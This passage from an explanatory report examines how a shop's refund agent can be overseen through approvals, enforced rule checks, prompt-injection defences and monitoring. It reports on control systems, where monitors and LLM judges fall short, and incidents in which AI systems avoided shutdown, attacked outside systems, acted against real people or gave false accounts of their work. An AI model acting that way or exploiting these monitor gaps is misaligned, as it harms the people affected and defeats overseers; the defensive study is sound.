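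Anthropic has some evidence that people do engage with larger decisions. Users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

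But asking people less often does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote rules for when the agent should ask; they saw only about 11 prompts, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

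Some of those approvals were harmless, such as a call to confirm a flight, and nobody was spending their own money. The rules also determined which prompts people in the second group saw, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

Giving the supervisor better information looks more promising. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when shown a short description of the next action, and 32.5% when shown the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log. They approved 24.2% when the screen contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one place. The benefit of this last change is uncertain because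 the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

If the agent overlooks the earlier $30 refund on the espresso machine and requests another $240, a prompt that says "Refund $240 for a $240 espresso machine?" looks fine to the supervisor. The supervisor could spot the error if the prompt said "This would bring total refunds to $270 on a $240 order." *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight needs an independent basis for judgment, so the total should come from the payment records and not from the agent's own summary.

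A clearer display can also give supervisors false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop should therefore test a new display with seeded errors before relying on it.

More careful approval also holds up more legitimate refunds. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants refused 8% of legitimate requests with the simplest screen and 14% with the fourth. Suppose 15 of the shop's 500 large refunds are wrong and its staff perform like these volunteers. The fourth screen would stop about five more wrong refunds a month and hold up about 28 more legitimate ones. The real number held up would probably be lower, because approvers who expect half of all requests to be unsafe have reason to be suspicious. Still, a colleague should review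 each refusal before the shop turns the customer down.

The shop's $200 threshold also selects actions for approval by price, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's impact. The shop can't recall a misdirected email, so by that measure it matters more than a wrong $210 refund, yet no one approves the agent's emails. At two emails per case, approving them all would take about 167 hours a month. If 1% go to an address that isn't on the order, approving only those 200, at two minutes each, would take less than seven hours.

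## Constraint: which limits on action can be enforced

The shop could save even those seven hours of review by making it impossible for the agent to email an address that isn't on the order. This requires an enforced constraint, because an instruction in the prompt holds only if the model produces the right output. The same is true of a trained constraint, a tendency the developer builds into the model, such as declining to reveal personal data.

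Training is also a poor way to impose one shop's rules. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that training shapes general tendencies but can't enforce the specific rules of a deployment. For example, the developer of the refund agent's model doesn't know about the shop's $200 threshold. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore has the agent's owner write and sign the rules, and has software apply them at the boundary between the agent and its tools, without changing the model's training.

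### How often agents break rules they were only told

Instructions can fail, as they did with Replit's assistant and in the pressure tests that Richard and colleagues cite. But clearer wording made Grok 4 much less likely to avoid shutdown.

Bhardwaj measured rule-breaking in more ordinary work. Seven models acted as financial advisers in six-turn conversations. Each model had 30 conversations with the rules in its prompt and 30 without. Some rules were "hard", meaning a single breach counts as a failure. These included rules against leaking personal information, trading without authorization and leaving out risk warnings. The software logged breaches of these rules but did not block them, so the results show what the models did when they had only instructions.

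| Model | Hard rules kept, with rules in the prompt | Hard rules kept, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% |

The instructions made a statistically significant difference only for the last two models. The percentages also make the models look more compliant than they were, because they give the average share of hard rules kept, not the share of conversations without a breach. Even with the rules in their prompts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.2 hard breaches per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.9. Some of these breaches may be no worse than a missing risk warning, and they were judged by another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which can make mistakes.

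If the agent ignored the instruction about addresses in one case in a thousand, it would misdirect emails in ten cases a month at the shop's volume. The instruction is still worth writing, because an agent that follows it makes fewer requests that a check has to refuse.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to withhold a permission. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent's payment key could allow refunds to the original card but no payments to new accounts. Its database account could show only the orders of the customer whose case is open. If that customer tricked the agent into looking for other people's orders, the database would not return them.

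But the agent needs some dangerous permissions to do its job, so something has to check how it uses them. In 1972, James Anderson described such a checker in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor, as it came to be known, has three properties:

- It sees every action. For the shop, this means keeping the payment key in a gateway that all refunds pass through. If the agent could also run its own code and find a copy of the key, it could go around the gateway.
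- Nobody it controls can tamper with it. The agent must have no way to edit the rules or the record of past refunds.
- It is small enough to verify. Engineers can examine all of it and show that it is correct.

The last property explains why a monitor can support stronger claims than the agent can. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a harmful behaviour that may have to occur no more than once in a million demands. By the rule of three, showing this by testing the agent would take 3 million cases without the behaviour, which is 25 years of the shop's business. In an afternoon, an engineer can read a twenty-line check on refund amounts and work out what it does with every possible amount.

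Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to surround AI components with simpler guards, some of them conventional software, so that the case for the whole system needs only weak assumptions about the AI. They recognise that some guards need AI themselves to perceive the world. A guard can compare $210 with $200 without AI, but it needs AI to decide whether a photograph shows a cracked water tank, and it would then share some of the agent's weaknesses.

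### What a monitor can enforce in theory

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well engineers build it. The theory treats a rule as a set of permitted trajectories and distinguishes two kinds:

- A safety property says that nothing bad happens. If a trajectory violates it, there is a point by which the violation has occurred, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "No refund before an identity check" is a safety property.
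- A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. However long a trajectory has run, it could still go on to satisfy the property. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since an answer could still arrive on day 400.

In 2000 Fred Schneider proved that a monitor which watches a single run, and can only halt it, enforces safety properties alone. The main steps of the argument are short:

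1. The monitor has to decide on the basis of what has happened so far.
2. If it rejects a run, it therefore does so after some finite sequence of actions.
3. It would halt any other run that began with the same sequence, whatever was going to come next.
4. So every run it rejects has an opening that no continuation could redeem, and this is the definition of a safety property.

The result is only an upper limit, because a halting monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Answer within 48 hours" is a safety property, since a missed deadline is a violation at a definite time. But halting the agent at hour 47 can't prevent the violation, because the deadline still passes and the customer gets no answer.

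Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors can enforce some non-safety properties if they can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose the shop wants a note on the order for every refund. When the agent requests a refund, it may still write the note afterward, so a halting monitor has no reason to intervene. An editing monitor can hold the refund until the agent writes the note, then let both through. It can also enforce the 48-hour rule by passing the case to staff at hour 47.

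Holding an action works only if the agent can carry on without its result. A refund can wait a few minutes, but the agent can't plan its next step without the result of an order lookup. An action that the monitor inserts has to be simple enough for the monitor to get right, such as forwarding a case rather than deciding whether the customer deserves a refund.

Rules about information are even harder to enforce. Whether an email reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and one run can't show this. Designers usually settle for a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as blocking all outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file.

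### Three rules for the refund agent

Here are three rules for the shop's payment gateway, in plain pseudocode:

```
BEFORE issue_refund(customer, order, amount):

    # identity check before refund
    IF this case has no passed identity check for customer:
        BLOCK and tell the agent why

    # cumulative cap per customer
    IF refunds to customer in last 30 days + amount > $500:
        BLOCK and pass the case to staff

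    # cap per refund
    IF amount > $200 AND staff have not approved this exact refund:
        HOLD until staff decide

    ALLOW, and add amount to the customer's total
```

All three are safety properties. The cap per refund comes last so that staff don't spend time on a refund that another rule would block.

In the espresso machine case, the first five steps are lookups and an email, so the rules don't apply. At step 6 the agent requests a $210 refund without having checked the customer's identity, so the gateway blocks the request and gives the reason. The agent runs the check, the customer passes, and the agent requests the refund again. With the earlier $30, the customer's total would be $240, which is below $500. But the $210 refund is above $200, so the gateway holds the payment until a staff member approves it. The agent then finishes as before, having made two extra tool calls.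 A monitor that could only halt the agent would have ended the case at the first request, and the customer would not have received the refund.

For these rules to work, the approval has to cover the exact refund, or the agent could reuse an approval for $210 to pay $2,100. The gateway also has to update the customer's total at the moment it allows a payment. Otherwise, if a customer has already received $400 and two open cases each request $90, the gateway could calculate a total of $490 for each request and allow both, bringing the actual total to $580.

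The rules would also let the agent pay $240 without approval by splitting it into two refunds of $120. The shop could prevent this by requiring approval once a customer's unapproved refunds total more than $200. It would then not need a separate cap per refund, because any single refund above $200 would also exceed the limit on the total.

A correct rule can still fail if its data are wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles this by splitting each contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the shop's refund records arrive a day late, the assumption behind the cumulative cap is false, and the gateway will allow payments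 it should block.

Now suppose the agent's last email confirms the refund and adds that the espresso machine is safe to use in the meantime. Water from the cracked tank could reach the electrics and injure the customer. Every rule permits this email, and so would a rule about addresses, because the address is correct and the danger comes from the meaning of the added sentence.

### Checking rules at the tool call

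Several research systems enforce rules like the shop's. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. AgentSpec works as follows:

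1. The model proposes an action.
2. Before the action runs, AgentSpec looks for rules with a matching trigger.
3. It evaluates each rule's checks against the user's request, the trajectory so far and the proposed action.
4. If all of a rule's checks are true, it applies the response. It can stop the task, ask the user, run a different action or have the model reconsider.
5. If no rule applies, the action runs.

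Having the model reconsider is the weakest response, since the outcome again depends on the model.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories in which the programs did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91% of programs overall, but only 3 of 25 in their worst category, programs that leak secrets through side effects such as timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless, so the rules would have interrupted some acceptable work.

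Another test used an agent that controls a robotic arm. The rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks it carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero. Its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, a negligible delay for agents that take 10 to 25 seconds per task.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, which probably improved the results. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less dependable. When given a vague request to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant. Some of its rules for sensitive files covered only the files named in its examples.

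### Proving the policy before use

AgentSpec applies a rule faithfully even if its author made a mistake in the code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to catch such mistakes before the agent starts work:

1. The user describes a rule in ordinary language, such as "no refund above $200 without approval".
2. A language model writes a policy function, p, and the conditions that should hold before and after it runs. It asks the user about anything ambiguous.
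3. The system tests the function and repairs it until the tests pass or it reaches a set number of attempts.
4. A program verifier tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}. This notation means that if C_pre is true before p runs, C_post is true afterwards. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error report to revise its work.
5. In use, a language model reads each proposed action and fills in the function's inputs. The function then allows or refuses the action.

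For the shop's cap, C_pre could require the amount to be a positive number. C_post could require that if the function returns "allow", the amount is at most $200 or staff have approved it. The proof covers every possible amount, including those no tester thought of.

But the proof covers only the function. If the model writes the wrong condition at step 2, the verifier proves that the function meets the wrong condition, so Miculicich and colleagues want users to check the conditions themselves. The model can also misread the action at step 5. If the agent requests $900 and the model reads $90, the function correctly allows $90 and the shop pays $900. The shop can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call, where it is a number in a labelled field.

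Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50% to 64% of attempts, depending on the model. With VeriGuard, none succeeded. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
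| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 85.1% |

Three of the four models had task completion rates 9 to 15 percentage points lower than when they worked undisturbed. Claude Sonnet 4 completed slightly fewer tasks with the defence than without it, although an undefended agent can complete its task and also carry out the attacker's instructions.

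These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself, which matters for inputs outside the benchmark. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, though its agents completed fewer tasks on average. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification.

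The experiment does show what halting costs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers compared several responses to a violation:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

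A monitor that can only halt responds by ending the task. This response scores zero partly because every run in this test contained an attack. If the shop ended every case that broke a rule, it would lose only those cases, but they would include the espresso machine refund. Asking the model for a new plan without blocking anything leaves the decision to the model, and some attacks get through.

### Permissions that shrink unless someone approves

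A fixed policy has to permit whatever the agent might need in any case, so in most cases it permits too much. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to each task separately:

1. A language model reads the user's task and lists the tool calls it requires, with limits on their inputs.
2. Progent checks every tool call against the list and blocks anything that no rule allows.
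3. After each tool result, the model can propose a new list.
4. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about formulas, determines whether the new list would permit anything that the old one did not.
5. If it would not, the change takes effect at once. If it would, the change needs approval.

Suppose a customer's complaint contains a hidden instruction to send other customers' addresses to an outside account. The instruction might mislead both the agent and the model that writes the list. But without approval, the set of permitted actions can only stay the same or shrink, so the agent can't email a new address until that permission is approved.

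Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the benchmark that Miculicich and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of the changes to the list in AgentDojo needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, it does not cover harmful text, and a malicious tool result could lead to looser limits. The approval step answers the last objection only if the approver is careful. Progent can approve expansions automatically, which would bring the risk back. A person might not do much better, since professional testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The shop's safest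 setting is to refuse all expansions and pass those cases to staff, although the agent could have finished some of them.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Some rules require qualities that no gateway can guarantee, such as a polite tone. Bhardwaj addresses these rules with behavioural contracts, which adapt a long-standing method for specifying ordinary software. A contract sets out preconditions for starting, invariants that describe acceptable states, limits on actions, and recovery steps. Its rules are either hard or soft, and an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers quickly.

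An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two statements are true:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

For example, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, the refund agent could briefly break a tenth of its soft rules and would have two steps to recover from anything worse.

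Recovery helps with rule-breaking as it does with other errors. If an agent complies at each of T independent steps with probability q, and recovers from a violation with probability r, Bhardwaj shows that the chance that it recovers from every violation is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

For q = 0.99 and T = 100, the chance of a run without violations is 36.6%. With r = 0.95, the chance that the agent repairs every violation is at least 95%. With the same q and r, the refund agent, which takes eight steps, fails to repair a violation in at most 40 cases a month.

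This helps when the agent writes a rude sentence in a draft, because it can rewrite the sentence, but not when it emails a stranger, because r is then zero. Recovery also depends heavily on the model. In Bhardwaj's twelve-turn conversations, a corrective prompt always worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 50% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3.

The main experiment does not show that contracts improve behaviour on soft rules. Agents with contracts averaged 6.15 soft violations per conversation, compared with 0.10 for agents without them. Bhardwaj interprets this as a benefit, because contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But according to the paper, the same evaluator scored both groups, so it should have found violations in either. The long list of rules may have made the agents behave worse, or the scoring may have differed in some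 way. Either explanation would undermine the claimed benefit.

A shop gains less from having a second agent check the refund agent's work if the two tend to fail on the same cases. If each breaks a rule in 5% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of cases, or 25 a month. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether failures are independent in 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either did. At that rate, both of the shop's agents would fail in about 470 cases a month. Using a different model for the second agent made their failures less correlated in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference.

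### Harms that no rule names

The main objection to enforced constraints is that rules can't capture open-ended harm. The shop could write a hundred rules and still not foresee an email that calls a broken espresso machine safe. Richard and colleagues partly agree. They point out that a goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything a verifier can prove, so they recommend applying executable constraints to the boundaries of an agent's role.

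Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for deciding which requirements belong in a monitor. It asks whether the monitor can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether intervention can come early enough without defeating the task, and whether records can later show what happened. The shop's requirements give different answers:

| Requirement | Result of the test | How to handle it |
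|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | Observable, clear and checkable in time | Enforce it at the tool call |
| Similar complaints receive similar refunds | Apparent only across many cases, but the records show it | Audit it afterwards |
| Goodwill refunds are reasonable | People disagree about what is reasonable | Leave it to human judgment |
| The model's developer does not keep customer data | The shop can't observe it | Settle it when choosing a supplier |

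Defenders of enforcement reply that rules don't have to capture every harm, because an agent's actions that can do serious harm are few and easy to name. This is largely true of the refund agent, which can do serious damage only by sending money or email. Adding a rule that total refunds on an order can't exceed its price would block the $270 in refunds on a $240 order that a busy approver might miss.

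Dangerous actions are much harder to list and recognise when an agent has general tools. A tool that issues refunds has one effect and a labelled amount, but a tool that runs any command can delete a temporary file or a company's database. Koch and Wellbrock cite WebGuard, a study in which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites.

How easy it is to name dangerous actions therefore depends partly on the system's design. The shop can give its agent a few narrow tools and block everything it has not explicitly allowed. If the list of allowed actions is incomplete, the result is mostly refused requests and unfinished cases. The shop can also keep the agent's limits separate from the rest of its specification, in what *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) calls a separately versioned "operating envelope". Staff could then change the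 $200 threshold without rewriting anything else, and they would know which limit applied during each test.

Narrow tools can even prevent some harmful text. If the email tool fills in a fixed template for confirmations, the agent can supply the amount and the date but can't add advice about the espresso machine. The template would cover about half of the agent's 20,000 emails a month. The rest, such as requests for photographs, need free text, so the shop has to rely on monitoring to catch bad advice in them.

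## Monitoring: detecting problems while the agent runs

If the agent emails a customer that a cracked espresso machine is safe to use, the shop's gateway lets the email through because the email breaks no rule. Catching the mistake requires monitoring, where a person or a program reads what the agent sends.

Monitoring is easily confused with logging, evaluation and enforcement. Logging keeps records, but somebody has to read them to detect a problem. Evaluation happens before release, on cases that testers choose. Enforcement blocks actions that break a rule. A monitor becomes part of enforcement when the scaffold holds each action until the monitor has given a verdict. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, describes this as a core approach to overseeing agents.

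### What the shop can watch

| What to watch | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent refunds a customer who had a refund yesterday | Why the agent made the call |
| Changes in the environment | The payment provider's records show two refunds for one broken grinder | Harm outside the shop's systems, such as bad advice |
| Written reasoning | The agent writes that a threat of a bad review justifies a full refund | Anything the agent does not write down |
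| Internal activations | A detector finds a pattern that went with deception in earlier tests | Problems that nobody built a detector for |
| Trends across many runs | Refunds on one courier's parcels double in a month | A single serious mistake |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The shop rents its model, so it can't see the activations, and the developer may show it only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the shop can see every tool call, because they all pass through its own gateway.

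An agent's record of its tool calls can differ from what the calls did. For example, if the confirmation of a refund is lost, the agent may treat the refund as failed and issue it again. A monitor that checks only the agent's record would find one failed refund and one successful one, and miss the duplicate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 8 of the agent's 80,000 monthly actions are harmful. The shop buys a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. In an average month, it produces

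- 8 × 0.90 ≈ 7 true alarms
- 79,992 × 0.01 ≈ 800 false alarms

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is genuine, from a monitor that sounds excellent. This is the base-rate problem. When harm is rare, a small error rate on a huge number of harmless actions swamps the real detections. The share of alarms that are genuine, called precision, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of actions that are harmful (here 0.0001), r is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

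Even if the monitor caught all eight harmful actions, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or roughly seven false alarms a month.

Checking 807 alarms takes 40 hours at three minutes each. Staff would see about 27 alarms a day, with a genuine one about every four days. People readily approve dangerous commands after a long run of safe ones, so staff would probably dismiss some of the seven genuine alarms too.

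The shop can cut false alarms by judging whole cases instead of single actions. If the eight harmful actions fall in eight different cases and the error rates stay the same, 10,000 cases produce about 100 false alarms. But the shop can judge a whole case only after the agent has finished it and sent the money.

### Adding a second look

Another way to deal with false alarms is tiered review, in which a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags. Suppose the shop has an AI model read the full record of each flagged case. The model confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, and staff review only the alarms it confirms or fails to clear.

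| | True alarms for staff | False alarms for staff | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor only | 7.2 | 800 | 40 |
| With a second tier | 6.5 | 40 | 2.3 |
| With a second tier and a more sensitive first tier | 7.1 | 200 | 10 |

The second tier makes the amount of review manageable, but it misses some real problems and can't recover any that the first tier missed. In the last row, the first tier is therefore assumed to catch 98% of harmful actions and flag 5% of harmless ones. The shop then spends eight more hours a month on review and catches about one more harmful action every two months. The extra time may be worth it if that action is sending a customer's address to a stranger, but not if it is a $60 refund.

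The 95% figure has to hold for actions that the first monitor has already flagged, which are the odd-looking ones. A judge that clears 95% of ordinary actions may do much worse on these.

OpenAI uses a tiered monitoring system on its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* sets out the plan, which OpenAI published in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

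Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor some training and use of models with tools. The new system covers all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers every use of the more capable Astra model with tools.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing the system covers, and reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers.

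### What delay costs

When OpenAI's system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the plan is for them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop, which is sensible for a model that might be breaking into other companies' computers. The rule is practical only if top-priority alerts are rare. If the shop paused its agent for every alarm staff could not clear, and they could not clear one in ten of the 807, the agent would pause almost three times a day.

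OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, but counts from when the system surfaces the activity rather than when the activity begins. A problem could therefore run for an hour even if everyone met their targets. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 1,800 actions in that hour.

Fast detection matters more when the harm is still growing. An alarm can't undo an email that has already reached a stranger, but a false note about a courier keeps doing damage until someone finds it. If the note causes five wrong refunds of $60 a day, the shop loses $300 if someone finds it after a day and $9,000 if it takes a month.

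So the shop needs its fastest checks on single actions it can't reverse, and it has to run them before the action happens. If an AI model takes five seconds to read an email or a refund request, checking the three in the espresso machine case adds 15 seconds, a delay that someone waiting for an email won't notice. A daily report is quick enough for most problems that build slowly.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own testing in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming them.

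### AI models as judges

Reading 10,000 trajectories a month at three minutes each would take a person 500 hours, so AI judges do much of the reading. A judge is a language model that receives the agent's goal, the record of what the agent did, and a question such as "Did the agent do anything unnecessary that could cause harm?" Researchers test judges by comparing their answers with those of people who have studied the same trajectories.

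*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models. Experts marked whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. None of the 12 LLM judges tested reached 70% precision on success, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge called successful had failed. The fixed rules that benchmarks normally use had 84% precision but identified only 56% of the successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had put the name of a national park in a full sentence.

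The results were much worse for side effects, which matter more for monitoring. One judge, based on the small model GPT-4o mini, caught 71% of the side effects, but only about 7% of its flags were correct. It therefore raised roughly ten flags for each actual side effect, which means that at most about a tenth of the trajectories had one. This is the base-rate problem in real data, although the judge was also weak.

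The judges tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. One agent, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. Another opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Judges can also be misled on purpose. A judge for the refund agent should therefore have the payment provider's records as well as the agent's own account.

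Newer judges do better at recognising success. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 trajectories of agents that operate phones. The students agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before they settled their differences by discussion. The best judge matched the final labels in 90.9% of cases. Its simple design showed the model the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, and none of the more elaborate designs was significantly more accurate. With one model, the simple judge used about 3,500 tokens per trajectory, while another judge with nearly the same accuracy used 21,900.

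About half of these trajectories were failures, so the 90.9% figure reflects how judges perform when problems are common. It could mislead a shop where problems are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases, a shop with 10,000 cases a month, nearly all of them harmless, would get about 900 false alarms.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on data from Lù and colleagues. Between 77% and 89% of the runs that language-model judges called successful were in fact successful, a clear improvement, but the judges recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. They detected loops well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but side effects poorly, with scores of 27% to 34%. (F1 is high only if both precision and the share of real cases found are high.) The side-effect scores are rough because the sample contained only 19 trajectories with side effects, but they give no sign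 that the problem has been solved.

Detecting unsafe behaviour is difficult partly because people also disagree about what is unsafe. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 trajectories as safe or unsafe and gave the same label to 80.0% of them. A judge based on GPT-5.4 matched individual annotators 78.1% of the time, about as often as they matched each other. When both annotators gave the same label, the judge matched it 85.2% of the time. A better judge cannot resolve cases that have no agreed answer. The shop can reduce the number of such cases by writing down what counts as harm, which it has to do anyway for its constraints.

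The task also affects the score. In *DailySafe* (2026), a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety labels in 269 of 300 interactions, but these were conversations without tool use. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), agents that operate computers are especially hard to judge because their trajectories can run to hundreds of steps and each step depends on the ones before it. The refund agent takes only eight steps, so it should be easier to judge.

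### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. When the agent refunds $240, the tool call looks the same whether the agent found that the tank was cracked or gave in to a threat of a bad review. The chain of thought may show the agent's reason before the refund is issued.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for AI safety, but accepts that it misses some misbehaviour. Later measurements are broadly consistent with this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors which saw only actions. It also found that leading models were mostly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer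 reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning doesn't have to describe exactly how the model reached its answer. This responds to the common objection that the reasoning may not be faithful in that sense. A monitor needs to identify particular facts about the agent's actions, such as whether one will cause harm. If the agent writes "the customer is angry, so I'll refund everything" and then refunds everything, the monitor has enough information to flag the refund, even if the customer's anger was only part of the cause.

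But the reasoning has to carry some information about what the agent does. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes this exact. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the final action. Reading the reasoning can improve on reading the prompt alone only if

I(Z; O | X) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a reader who already knows X learns about O from Z. If the refund agent writes "I will treat this customer fairly" before every refund, whether or not the refund is correct, this quantity is zero and the sentence is useless to a monitor. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to understand reasoning that contains the information.

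Written reasoning can stop being informative in several ways, the most direct being that models may no longer need to write it. A Chinese news report on AISI's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

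These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary work. But even the older limit was more than enough for the refund agent. Subtracting $30 from $240 takes a few seconds of thought, so the agent could reach almost any of its decisions, including bad ones, without writing out its reasoning.

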